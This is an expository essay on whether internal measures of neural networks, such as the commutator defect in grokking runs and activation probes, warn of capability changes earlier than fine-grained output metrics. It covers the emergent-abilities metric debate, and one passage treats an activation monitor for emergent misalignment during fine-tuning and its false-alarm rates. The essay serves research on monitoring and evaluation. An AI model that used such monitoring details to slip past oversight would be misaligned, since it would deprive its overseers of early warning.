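# Do internal measures of a neural network warn of a change earlier than fine-grained behavioral metrics?

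## What is being compared and how lead time is counted

A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, a training program runs the network on some examples, calculates how its error would change if each weight (one of the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes) moved slightly, and shifts the weights to reduce the error. The list of those rates of change is the gradient. Some abilities improve evenly during training, while others seem to appear all at once, after thousands of steps in which the network's answers got no better. Researchers have therefore looked for earlier signs of the change in the network's weights, gradients, and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output). They have found many such signs, but it is much less clear how many of them come earlier than the signs they could have found by examining the outputs closely.

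Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained small transformers (the network design used in current language models) to do arithmetic modulo 97. The network receives two whole numbers below 97 and must give, for instance, the remainder when their sum is divided by 97. Xu used half the pairs for training and the other half for testing. The networks fitted the training pairs early but answered the test pairs correctly only much later. In one run on addition, accuracy on the test pairs reached 90% at step 3,100, but an internal measure that Xu calls the commutator defect had already begun to rise sharply at step 2,000. It measures how far apart the weights end up when the network takes two updates in opposite orders from the same starting point. The gap was 1,100 steps in this run and ranged from 600 to 1,600 over 12 such runs.

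The share of correct answers is a coarse measure, though. A network can raise its probability for the right remainder from 1% to 20% and still answer wrongly every time. Suppose nobody plotted this probability, or its logarithm, during the run. If it started to climb at step 2,900, the internal measure changed 900 steps before anything in the outputs. But it could equally have started at step 2,000 or 1,700, and then anyone watching the outputs closely enough would have seen the change as soon or sooner, without examining the network's internals.

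### Terms

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training program saves at a given step. The loss is the error score that training lowers. For a network that gives a probability to each possible answer, it is usually the mean negative log-probability of the correct one,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer $y_i$ on input $x_i$. Training loss runs over the examples the network learns from, test loss over examples that the researchers keep back. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network's answer is right. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given quantity from the activations. Grokking is generalization to unseen examples that comes long after the network has fitted its training examples. Training accuracy is nearly perfect early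 on, test accuracy stays low over a long plateau, and then test accuracy climbs steeply, as in Xu's run.

An internal measure is a number calculated from a network's weights, gradients or activations, such as a probe's reading or the commutator defect. A behavioral metric is calculated from the outputs alone, including output probabilities. A thresholded metric, such as accuracy, is a behavioral metric that scores each answer as right or wrong. A continuous metric, such as test loss or log-probability, is a behavioral metric that changes with any change in the output probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, uses the term "progress measure" only for an internal measure that varies continuously as a mechanism forms and can therefore change before the behavior does. Nanda and colleagues built well-known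 progress measures for a grokking network in 2023.

### From accuracy to the whole output distribution

Behavioral metrics vary in how fine-grained they are, and accuracy is the coarsest. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 35%, accuracy does not change, but the log-probability of the right answer rises by 3.0 (in natural logarithms). Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some emergent abilities, which are skills that seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones, may appear abrupt because of this kind of coarse scoring.

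Mean loss reflects the rise in probability but averages it with everything else the network is learning. If a skill matters for one word in a thousand and the loss on those words falls from 5 to 1, the mean falls by only 0.004, which is too small to notice on a plot. Computing the loss separately for each example, or for each position in a text, lets one look at those that bear on the skill. Barez and colleagues describe a score that Olsson and colleagues devised to measure a language model's use of earlier text. The score is the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It changes abruptly within a narrow window of training, during which the total loss shows only a small bump.

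Even the loss on a single example depends only on the probability of the correct answer. If a network keeps giving that answer 20% while its two wrong answers go from 70% and 10% to 40% each, accuracy and loss stay the same, although the network now treats the input differently. A measure of the whole output distribution detects this change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ with $q$ the old distribution and $p$ the new one, is 0.33 here. However, output distributions shift throughout training for reasons unrelated to the skill in question, so a metric that responds to every shift will produce more false alarms.

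### Two lead times

Let $t_{\text{int}}$ be the step at which an internal measure first moves detectably, $t_{\text{con}}$ the step at which the best continuous metric of the same change does, and $t_{\text{acc}}$ the step at which the thresholded metric rises. The lead over accuracy is $t_{\text{acc}} - t_{\text{int}}$, and most published figures are of this kind. The lead over the continuous metric is $t_{\text{con}} - t_{\text{int}}$. The two stand in a simple relation:

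$$t_{\text{acc}} - t_{\text{int}} = (t_{\text{con}} - t_{\text{int}}) + (t_{\text{acc}} - t_{\text{con}}).$$

An internal measure's lead over accuracy is its lead over the continuous metric plus the continuous metric's lead over accuracy. Only the first part is an advantage of looking inside the network. If log-probability in Xu's addition run began to rise at step 2,000, none of the published 1,100-step lead is such an advantage. If it began to rise at step 1,700, the internal measure changed 300 steps after log-probability did.

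Barez and colleagues describe a real example, from a language model that Chen and colleagues studied in 2024. Attention patterns that follow grammatical structure emerged during a sharp drop in the loss, before accuracy on a grammar benchmark improved. The patterns did appear earlier than the gain in accuracy, but a plot of the loss would have shown a change at about the same time as the patterns.

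The lead time also depends a good deal on how the events are dated. Xu dates the commutator defect at the beginning of its rise, the first step at which it exceeds both ten times its early level and a fixed floor of 20, but dates accuracy near the end of its rise, at 90%. Part of the lead is therefore the time accuracy takes to climb. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) uses the same rule for the defect but waits until test accuracy holds at 98% for three evaluations in a row, which can only lengthen the lead. Xu also asserts there that standard training metrics, including loss, give no advance warning of grokking. The example given is a model with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy. Both are thresholded metrics, so the example doesn't show when the test loss first moves.

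### What a clean sample leaves open

Many behaviors have no single answer whose probability one could look up. To find out how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, researchers draw answers from it and count the bad ones, and the number of draws then limits what they can detect. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the draws are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

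$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. For 44 answers without a failure, 3/n is 6.8% and the exact bound 6.6%, so the network may still fail about once in fifteen answers. For 10,000 answers the bound drops to 0.03%, or one in 3,300. Even that leaves room for rare failures: by Kaur's figures, a model that fails once in 10,000 trials has a 36.8% chance of getting through 10,000 of them without a fault.

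If the true failure rate grows a hundredfold during training, from 0.01% to 1%, a sample of 44 answers will still contain no failures 64% of the time at the end of that growth. The plotted rate will probably stay at zero throughout and then seem to jump. An internal measure that changed during that growth would be well ahead of the plotted rate, but a larger sample might have removed the lead entirely.

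The draws must also be independent, and often they are not. Test questions tend to come in families of paraphrases, and a network that answers one member safely will tend to answer the others safely too. Kaur's correction divides $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family and $\rho$ the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 questions are worth roughly 5,300, and the bound nearly doubles. (Kaur treats this as a rough guide rather than an exact bound.)

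### Conditions of a fair comparison

Both signals must come from the same checkpoints. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built an activation monitor for emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that can follow fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a narrow set of bad examples. They took a reading every ten steps. Across 24 runs that turned harmful, the alarm came before the behavior in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The mean lead was 0.4 steps, which is a tie when readings are ten steps apart.

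The two signals must also have the same rate of false alarms. An alarm that goes off at step 100 of every run may have a long lead time, but it can't distinguish runs where a change is coming from runs where none is. In *PaSBench-Video* (2026), a benchmark of AI warnings about dangers in streaming video, most models gave a median of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds' notice. A few gave more than 3, probably because they issued warnings so often that some came early by chance. In Xu's experiments, the commutator defect also grew in networks that never generalized, reaching 30–50 times its early level, well past the tenfold threshold in the onset rule. A fair test would first set each signal's threshold so that both go off equally often in runs where no change occurs, then compare lead times.

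Few studies have enough such runs, and the rule of three applies to them too. Nghiem and colleagues report no false alarms in the 12 held-out runs that stayed harmless, which gives an upper bound of 22% on the false-alarm rate per run if the runs are treated as independent. *AIGS* (2026), a paper on detecting shifts in data streams, points out that lead time alone does not penalize missed events, so these need to be counted alongside false alarms. In Xu's experiments on SCAN, a task in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, 12 runs grokked, but the reported lead times cover only the 11 that had a detectable onset with a positive lead.

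It is harder to ensure that both measures draw on equal knowledge of the task. Researchers usually derive a progress measure by analyzing the trained network and then compute it on checkpoints saved earlier in training, so they already know which solution training will reach. The measure should be compared with a continuous behavioral metric built with the same knowledge, such as the log-probability of the correct answer on only the inputs where that solution makes a difference. Comparing it with mean loss over all inputs gives the progress measure an unfair advantage.

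The internal and behavioral measures should also require similar amounts of computation. Xu's later paper measures the defect five times per checkpoint, and each measurement needs four forward and backward passes through the network, while test loss needs only forward passes. For networks this small, the difference hardly matters. The monitor of Nghiem and colleagues needs only 115 prompts per checkpoint, but to calibrate it they first had to do 48 fine-tuning runs and score 624 checkpoints for harmful behavior. The same effort could have gone into sampling a great many answers for a behavioral metric.

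Finally, researchers must fix the alarm rule before they look at the outcome, because a network has thousands of numbers they could track. If they try 20 meaningless signals, each with a 5% chance of rising at the right moment, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Kaur similarly asks for decision criteria in safety evaluations to be recorded before anyone decides about deployment.

### Retrospective and prospective tests

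In a retrospective test, researchers look for a signal in a finished run, while in a prospective test they fix the signal and its alarm rule before the outcome is known. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence for internal early warning is retrospective, and say such signals need prospective validation before anyone relies on them. Some tests fall between the two. Xu applied the tenfold rule from arithmetic to new tasks without changing it, and Nghiem and colleagues set their threshold on calibration runs and then applied it to runs on other datasets.

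Anyone deciding whether to stop a training run must judge prospectively, before the outcome is known. A false alarm wastes an expensive run, and a missed warning may leave a model with a dangerous, unplanned ability. If log-probabilities move as early as any internal measure, that person can rely on a measurement that takes little compute and that outside evaluators can also make wherever the developer exposes output probabilities. Otherwise, someone with access to the weights has to watch the internal measures and interpret a rising curve while it is still rising. This can be hard. In Xu's runs, the commutator defect had grown at least 513-fold by the end of training in every network that generalized and at most 47-fold in every network that did not, but early in training the two groups' curves overlapped.

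## Whether sudden jumps come from the way answers are scored

Researchers first argued about coarse scoring when comparing language models of different sizes, rather than following a model through training. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) inferred that emergent abilities, which only larger models have, could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. Three-digit addition is a standard example. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such figures, and the dispute affects how much it matters that an internal measure changes before accuracy does.

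If each sum has a three-digit answer and a model gets each digit right independently of the others, the share of correct digits is the cube root of the share of correct sums, which gives 22%, 43% and 93% for the three models. The second model is about twice the size of the first, and the third is 13 times the size of the second. Per tenfold increase in size, the share of correct sums grows by 21 percentage points between the first and second models and by 64 between the second and third, so progress seems to speed up. The share of correct digits grows by 64 points per tenfold increase and then by 44, so progress on that measure slows down a little.

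### Ten tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), put the point in general form. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly, as a power law, with the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0.$$

If $p$ is the probability of the right token, the loss is $-\log p$, so $p(N) = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$ rises smoothly too. Now let a task require $L$ right tokens in a row, with full marks for a perfect answer and nothing otherwise. If the tokens are independent,

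$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L}, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p).$$

The number of wrong tokens falls linearly as the per-token accuracy $p$ rises. Exact match stays near zero for most of that range and then rises sharply, and the rise is later and steeper for longer answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote this for models of different sizes, but the arithmetic also applies to successive checkpoints of one network. Suppose answers are ten tokens long and $p$ rises evenly from 0.5 to 1 over 1,000 training steps.

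| Step | $p$ | Exact match | Mean log-probability per token | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 | −0.69 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.003 | −0.60 | 4.5 |
| 600 | 0.80 | 0.11 | −0.22 | 2.0 |
| 800 | 0.90 | 0.35 | −0.11 | 1.0 |
| 866 | 0.93 | 0.50 | −0.07 | 0.7 |
| 900 | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Exact-match accuracy barely changes for 400 steps, then climbs steeply and passes 50% near step 866. Log-probability has visibly changed by step 100. If an internal measure gives a signal at step 80, it leads the change in log-probability by 20 steps and the point where accuracy passes 50% by 786. A paper that plotted only accuracy would report a lead of 786 steps.

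That lead also depends on the length of the answers, which is unrelated to the network's internals. Exact match would have passed 50% at step 414 with two-token answers, at step 741 with five-token answers and at step 972 with fifty-token answers. The same signal at step 80 would have had a lead of 334, 661 or 892 steps.

The 20-step lead isn't reliable either, because it depends on how small a rise in log-probability can be detected. In this example, log-probability rises from the first step, and step 100 is only the point at which the rise, about 0.1, is large enough to notice. If the measurements were clean enough to reveal a rise of 0.05, the change would be noticeable at step 51, and the internal signal would come 29 steps after it.

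More test questions would also make the early change detectable with exact match. The network gives a perfect answer once in 1,024 tries at the start and once in about 395 at step 100. With 100 questions, it will probably score zero both times. With 10,000, it will get about 10 right at the start and about 25 at step 100, a difference that rarely arises by chance. Both scores look like zero on an axis from 0 to 100%, so a plot would need a logarithmic scale to show the change.

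This argument assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is false. If a network always got either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, exact match would equal $p$ and rise just as evenly. At step 600 it would be 80% rather than 11%. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much of a real jump comes from multiplying probabilities. Jumps on multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer may be a single letter. A network scores a point only when it gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one, so a slow change in probabilities can turn many answers from wrong to right within a short stretch of training.

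### The tests on language and vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to get the right answer, and found that performance improved steadily with size instead.

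They also generated more test questions. Every model in the family, including the smallest, then scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. This is some evidence for the independence assumption, because $p^L$ predicts a geometric fall, and a network that got whole answers right or wrong at once would not show one. But they tested only four models, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether accuracy rises smoothly across that gap.

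Schaeffer and colleagues then surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks with published results for several model families. They reasoned that if abilities really appeared abruptly, they should do so under every sensible metric. Their score for emergence divides the range of a model family's performance by the typical difference between neighbouring model sizes, so it is high when most of the gain comes in one step. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence on this score. In a separate list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, more than 92% of emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

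The 92% would tell more if one also knew what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. If most of them do, most emergent abilities would fall under them whatever the cause. The paper makes a better point about chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, some 40 metrics and about ten model families, and among so many combinations a few will jump by accident. (The paper puts the total at about a million, though the three numbers multiply to 88,000.)

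BIG-Bench also includes the outputs of LaMDA, a family of Google language models, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. They took tasks on which multiple-choice accuracy had jumped and applied the Brier score, for which lower is better. It adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the ideal value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). The jumps disappeared with this continuous metric.

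In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. Small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, made errors that shrank smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild images suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single characters, but seemed to jump when a point required classifying several in a row correctly. A third architecture, trained on handwritten digits, behaved the same way.

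The vision experiments prove that the choice of metric can produce a sudden jump, but not that it produced the jumps seen in language models. The paper states in its limitations section that it does not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

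### How much evaporates

According to captions in the 2023 paper, claimed emergent abilities "evaporate" under a different metric or with better statistics. Berti and colleagues think this claim is overstated, though some of their reasons are stronger than others.

One complaint about edit distance is that it can score a badly wrong answer as nearly right. If a model answers 2724 to the sum 4237 + 5487, only one token is wrong, but the correct answer is 9724, so the model is off by 7,000. Edit distance is therefore a poor measure of arithmetic skill, but it can still serve as an early warning if it moves before accuracy does and because of the same change in the network.

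Berti and colleagues also object to the logarithmic axis on which Schaeffer and colleagues plot accuracy for the enlarged test set. Accuracy on the longer answers rises from below 10% for the second-largest model to nearly 100% for the largest, and a logarithmic axis makes this rise look small. Berti and colleagues are right that it is still a very large jump. But the logarithmic axis is the right one for someone who wants warning of the jump, because it gives a rise from 0.1% to 1% as much room as a rise from 10% to 100%. Their remaining complaints about the arithmetic tests are valid but fairly minor. The edit-distance curves have bumps, and the claimed match between the formula and the data has no error bounds.

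The more important cases are tasks where performance jumps even under metrics that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues, drawing on Wei and colleagues, name modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, and translation from French into English. For translation, the partial credit came from BLEU, which counts the runs of one to four words that a translation shares with a reference. BLEU takes a geometric mean over the four run lengths, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even a perfect three-word translation can score zero, since it contains no run of four words. BLEU can therefore change sharply despite giving partial credit, so a jump in it could still come from the scoring. For the other three tasks, the decisive test is whether the log-probability of the right answer jumped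 too.

Berti and colleagues also describe newer evidence, which is mixed. Sun and Wang (2025) analyzed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The fitted curves were continuous, although on some benchmarks performance fell again at large sizes. However, a curve fitted to hundreds of unrelated models would look smooth even if performance jumped in every model family, as long as the jumps happened at different sizes.

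In a controlled experiment, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the data, the model memorized almost none of the facts in them, even when each appeared thousands of times. Memorization rose sharply above that share. They found a similar threshold in model size. Both transitions appeared in validation loss (loss on held-out text), so they can't have come from scoring answers against a cutoff.

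### A tipping point in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) answers the 2023 paper most directly. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 language models from scratch on one corpus of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints of the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion training tokens. They plotted performance against pretraining loss, the average loss on the training text, rather than against size. Points from all three models fell on the same curve, so models with equal loss did equally well, whatever their size.

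On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved from the start as the loss came down. The other four were MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. On these, all three models stayed at chance level until the loss had fallen to about 2.2 and got gradually better after that. Du and colleagues therefore propose to define emergence by loss. Performance above chance is zero while the loss is at or above a threshold $\eta$, and some increasing function of the further fall in loss below it. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on model size roughly as

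$$\text{loss}(N) = L_{\infty} + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N},$$

where $L_{\infty}$ is the part that no increase in size can remove. The loss is below $\eta$ when $N$ exceeds $N_0(\eta - L_{\infty})^{-1/\alpha_N}$. A threshold in loss thus looks like a threshold in size to anyone who compares finished models, as Wei and colleagues did.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. Like accuracy, the probability of the correct choice improved only once the loss had dropped below the threshold. If the tipping point came from counting right answers, that probability should have risen gradually long before then.

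The Brier score did fall earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that it can fall without a model learning anything about the link between questions and answers, which is a concern for any continuous metric. On four-option questions whose answers are spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has a Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which looks twice as good. In their experiments, the Brier score was still no better than 0.75 when the loss reached the threshold, so the early improvement meant only that the models' guesses were becoming less lopsided.

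They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options, as the size of the reported values suggests, then random guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on the four tasks. By that standard, only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance. The smooth curve that replaced the jump would then mostly show changes in performance that was worse than chance.

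This is good evidence that a continuous metric can stay flat for a long time and then start to improve, though performance below the threshold climbs gradually rather than jumping. Du and colleagues applied the continuous metrics only to the two multiple-choice exams. For the mathematics problems, they report only exact match, scored after the model has written out its reasoning, so the flat stretch there could still result from multiplying many token probabilities together.

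The jumps on MMLU may have another explanation. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to models learning the multiple-choice format, citing earlier work. A model may have learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia but not that it should reply with the letter C. The probability of the letter would then stay at chance while the probability of the word "Canberra" rose. A behavioral metric that scored the text of the answers might have moved well before the loss reached 2.2, but Du and colleagues don't report one.

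The pretraining loss is a continuous behavioral metric, and it fell throughout training. A developer who had seen one model's performance change at a loss of 2.2 could watch for the next model to approach that value. That gives no warning for the first model. It also fails after a change of data, because losses aren't comparable across corpora or across ways of dividing text into tokens. The average loss can also hide differences in ability. Berti and colleagues cite a study by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models had matching perplexity (the exponential of the loss) but differed dramatically in what they could do.

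### Two clusters of training runs

Zhao and colleagues, the most recent to join the dispute, take a third position. Studies of scaling usually train one model at each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. In one experiment, 200 small transformers at each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the digits in reverse order and with markers for their positions. The test used 40-digit numbers.

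At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that largely failed. A scaling curve with only one run per size jumps when the run at one size happens to fail and the run at the next succeeds. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, the same data and settings produced a curve with a sudden jump for one seed and a nearly straight line for another. The share of successful runs (those above 20% accuracy) mostly grew gradually with size. The split into two groups appeared abruptly, when depth reached three layers or width reached two attention heads per layer, but at smaller sizes than the jump in the most common result.

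Exact match on 40-digit numbers is just the kind of metric that Schaeffer and colleagues warn about, so Zhao and colleagues built a continuous counterpart. For each test example $x$ in a set $X$ they take the highest loss on any token of the answer, and they average over examples:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_{i}\,\left[-\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right].$$

The runs still formed two clusters, so thresholding did not create the split. However, the maximum is a demanding score because it depends only on the token with the highest loss. If a network reduces its loss from 5 to 0.01 on 39 of 40 tokens and leaves the last at 5, the mean loss falls from 5 to 0.13 but the maximum stays at 5. During training, the maximum could therefore warn of a change nearly as late as exact match.

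Zhao and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their experiments with a pretrained language model, which use ordinary loss. They took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained 80 copies further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero on it. At 10%, they split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20%, all copies scored roughly 25% or higher. The distribution of MMLU loss at the 10% mixture also had more than one peak, and a statistical test rejected a single peak ($p < 0.001$). With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, all copies were already in the upper cluster at 10%.

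A score near zero on four-option questions means that the model doesn't produce a valid option, so the split on MMLU is largely between copies that had relearned the format and copies that had not. In a third experiment, which doesn't have this complication, small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, one based on sentence structure and one based only on word order. On sentences where the rules give different answers, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%. The loss formed clusters here too.

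These results show that two runs with identical settings can end up qualitatively different, so there is a real difference for a warning signal to predict. But they all describe networks at the end of training, so they don't show when the difference first becomes measurable, either inside the network or in its outputs. The distribution of overall training loss across the Qwen copies had a single smooth peak, with no trace of the two groups, so average loss probably wouldn't be a useful signal. The loss on the MMLU answers might separate the groups early in training or only at the end.

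### Why a smooth curve is not yet a forecast

An early rise in the continuous metric doesn't mean that a jump in exact match will follow. In the ten-token example, log-probability has visibly risen by step 100, but it would have risen just as much in a network that stops improving at $p = 0.8$. The two networks have identical log-probabilities until step 600, after which the second network's exact match stays at 11%. The internal signal at step 80 can't distinguish them either, unless it is missing or weaker in the network that stalls.

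With multiple-choice questions the link between log-probability and accuracy is weaker still. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a later paper by all three authors of the 2023 one and six others, followed the calculation of a score from its beginning to its end. First comes the log-probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write next. Exponentiating gives a probability. Dividing it by the total probability of the listed options gives the model's preference among them,

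$$p^{\text{choices}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{p^{\text{vocab}}(\text{correct})}{\sum_i p^{\text{vocab}}(\text{option}_i)},$$

and accuracy records whether the correct option has the largest share.

They traced this calculation for five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they computed the correlation between the score at each stage and the amount of computation spent on training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used log-probability. Restricting the probabilities to the listed options reduced this share to 40%. Switching to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy reduced the correlations further. The results were similar on the other benchmarks. The models date from early 2024 or before, but multiple-choice benchmarks still use this calculation.

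A model can start getting a multiple-choice question wrong even as it gives the correct option more probability, because the wrong options can gain probability too. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.010 and the three wrong ones 0.008, 0.006 and 0.004. The correct option has 36% of the total, the largest share, so the model answers correctly. After more training, the correct option has risen fivefold to 0.050, but the wrong ones have 0.070, 0.020 and 0.010. The correct option's share has fallen to 33%, and the model now picks the wrong option with 0.070. If the wrong options had stayed as they were, the correct option's share would have been 74%. To forecast accuracy, one must therefore also forecast how probability moves among the wrong options, and the log-probability of the correct option doesn't contain that information.

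This is compatible with the earlier paper, which recommended the Brier score because it made the jumps disappear. The two papers examine different properties, smoothness and predictability. A curve averaged over a benchmark can be smooth while the scores on individual questions fluctuate, and a smooth curve can bend at a point nobody predicted. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues state explicitly that continuous metrics such as the Brier score do not restore predictability.

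This makes it harder to choose a behavioral metric to compare with internal measures. The log-probability of the correct answer moves early, but it may do so for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question. Du and colleagues cite an example from Xia and colleagues (2023), in which the perplexity of correct and incorrect options fell together for most of pretraining and diverged only towards the end. A model that is only getting better at English will assign a higher probability to all four answers, so the log-probability of the correct answer would rise in many runs where accuracy never improves. The gap between the correct option and the most probable wrong one would be a more specific warning, but it may move later and be noisier. An internal measure could easily warn earlier than this gap but later than the log-probability of the correct answer.

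### Where this leaves internal measures

The metric argument makes an internal measure's lead over accuracy much less impressive. In the ten-token example, 766 of the 786 steps come from the scoring, and any output metric that follows $p$ would have shown the change that much earlier than accuracy. The same correction applies to grokking experiments that date generalization by test accuracy. If a paper reports an internal signal hundreds of steps ahead of exact match but doesn't include a curve for log-probability, its result is only weak evidence that internal measures warn earlier than fine-grained behavioral metrics.

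Internal measures may still be useful. Schaeffer, Du, Zhao and their respective colleagues all worked from model outputs, and none of them compared the timing of an internal measure with that of a continuous metric. Their results can show that accuracy reveals a change late, but they can't show that log-probability reveals it as early as any internal measure, or that it is as good at distinguishing runs that will succeed from runs that will stall.

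Some authors think that we can settle whether an ability is emergent only by looking inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues (2025), whom Berti and colleagues follow on this point, hold that an accuracy curve proves nothing either way. They ask for an internal mechanism, a compact description of the network that explains its behavior without reference to individual weights. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, likewise holds that debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. These views concern what counts as emergence and leave open whether internal changes come before behavioral ones, since a mechanism could meet the standard of Krakauer and colleagues and still form at the same step that log-probability starts to rise.

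An internal measure is most likely to warn of a change before behavioral metrics do when the continuous metrics are flat too. On MMLU, the models of Du and colleagues stayed at chance for a long stretch of training, both in accuracy and in the probability they gave the correct choice. Either the networks were learning nothing relevant during that stretch, so an internal measure had nothing to detect, or they were building something that did not yet affect their answers. Outputs alone can't show which, but researchers can test the question directly on small tasks where the loss stays flat while the network learns.

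## Tasks where the loss stays flat while the network learns

The standard example is sparse parity. A network receives a string of $n$ bits, each +1 or −1, and must output the product of $k$ of them, but nothing in the input indicates which $k$. With 50 bits and $k = 3$, there are 19,600 possible triples. Finding two of the three correct bits doesn't lower the loss, because the third is equally likely to preserve or flip their product. A network that uses only those two can do no better than assign each answer a probability of 50%, as it could before finding them. So even a continuous metric can stay flat here, for reasons unrelated to scoring cutoffs.

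Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task, from single neurons to small transformers, with fresh random examples at every step. In nearly all of them, loss and accuracy showed no visible change for a long time, and then the error fell rapidly. Two results are evidence against the idea that the weights wander at random until they happen to land on the right bits. If they did, some runs should succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million runs. Runs that started from the same weights but were trained on different examples also tended to finish at similar times, which random wandering wouldn't produce.

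### How the gradient finds the right bits

Barak and colleagues explain the hidden progress with a single neuron. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. All weights start at 1. If training simply rewards outputs that agree with the label $y$, the average push on weight $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\textstyle\sum_j x_j \ge 0\}\right],$$

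where the last factor is 1 when the bits sum to zero or more and 0 otherwise. Since $y$ is a product of $k$ bits, multiplying it by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. Multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of $k+1$. The shorter product has the larger average, in absolute size, over inputs with a positive sum, so training pushes the relevant weights harder. Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap.

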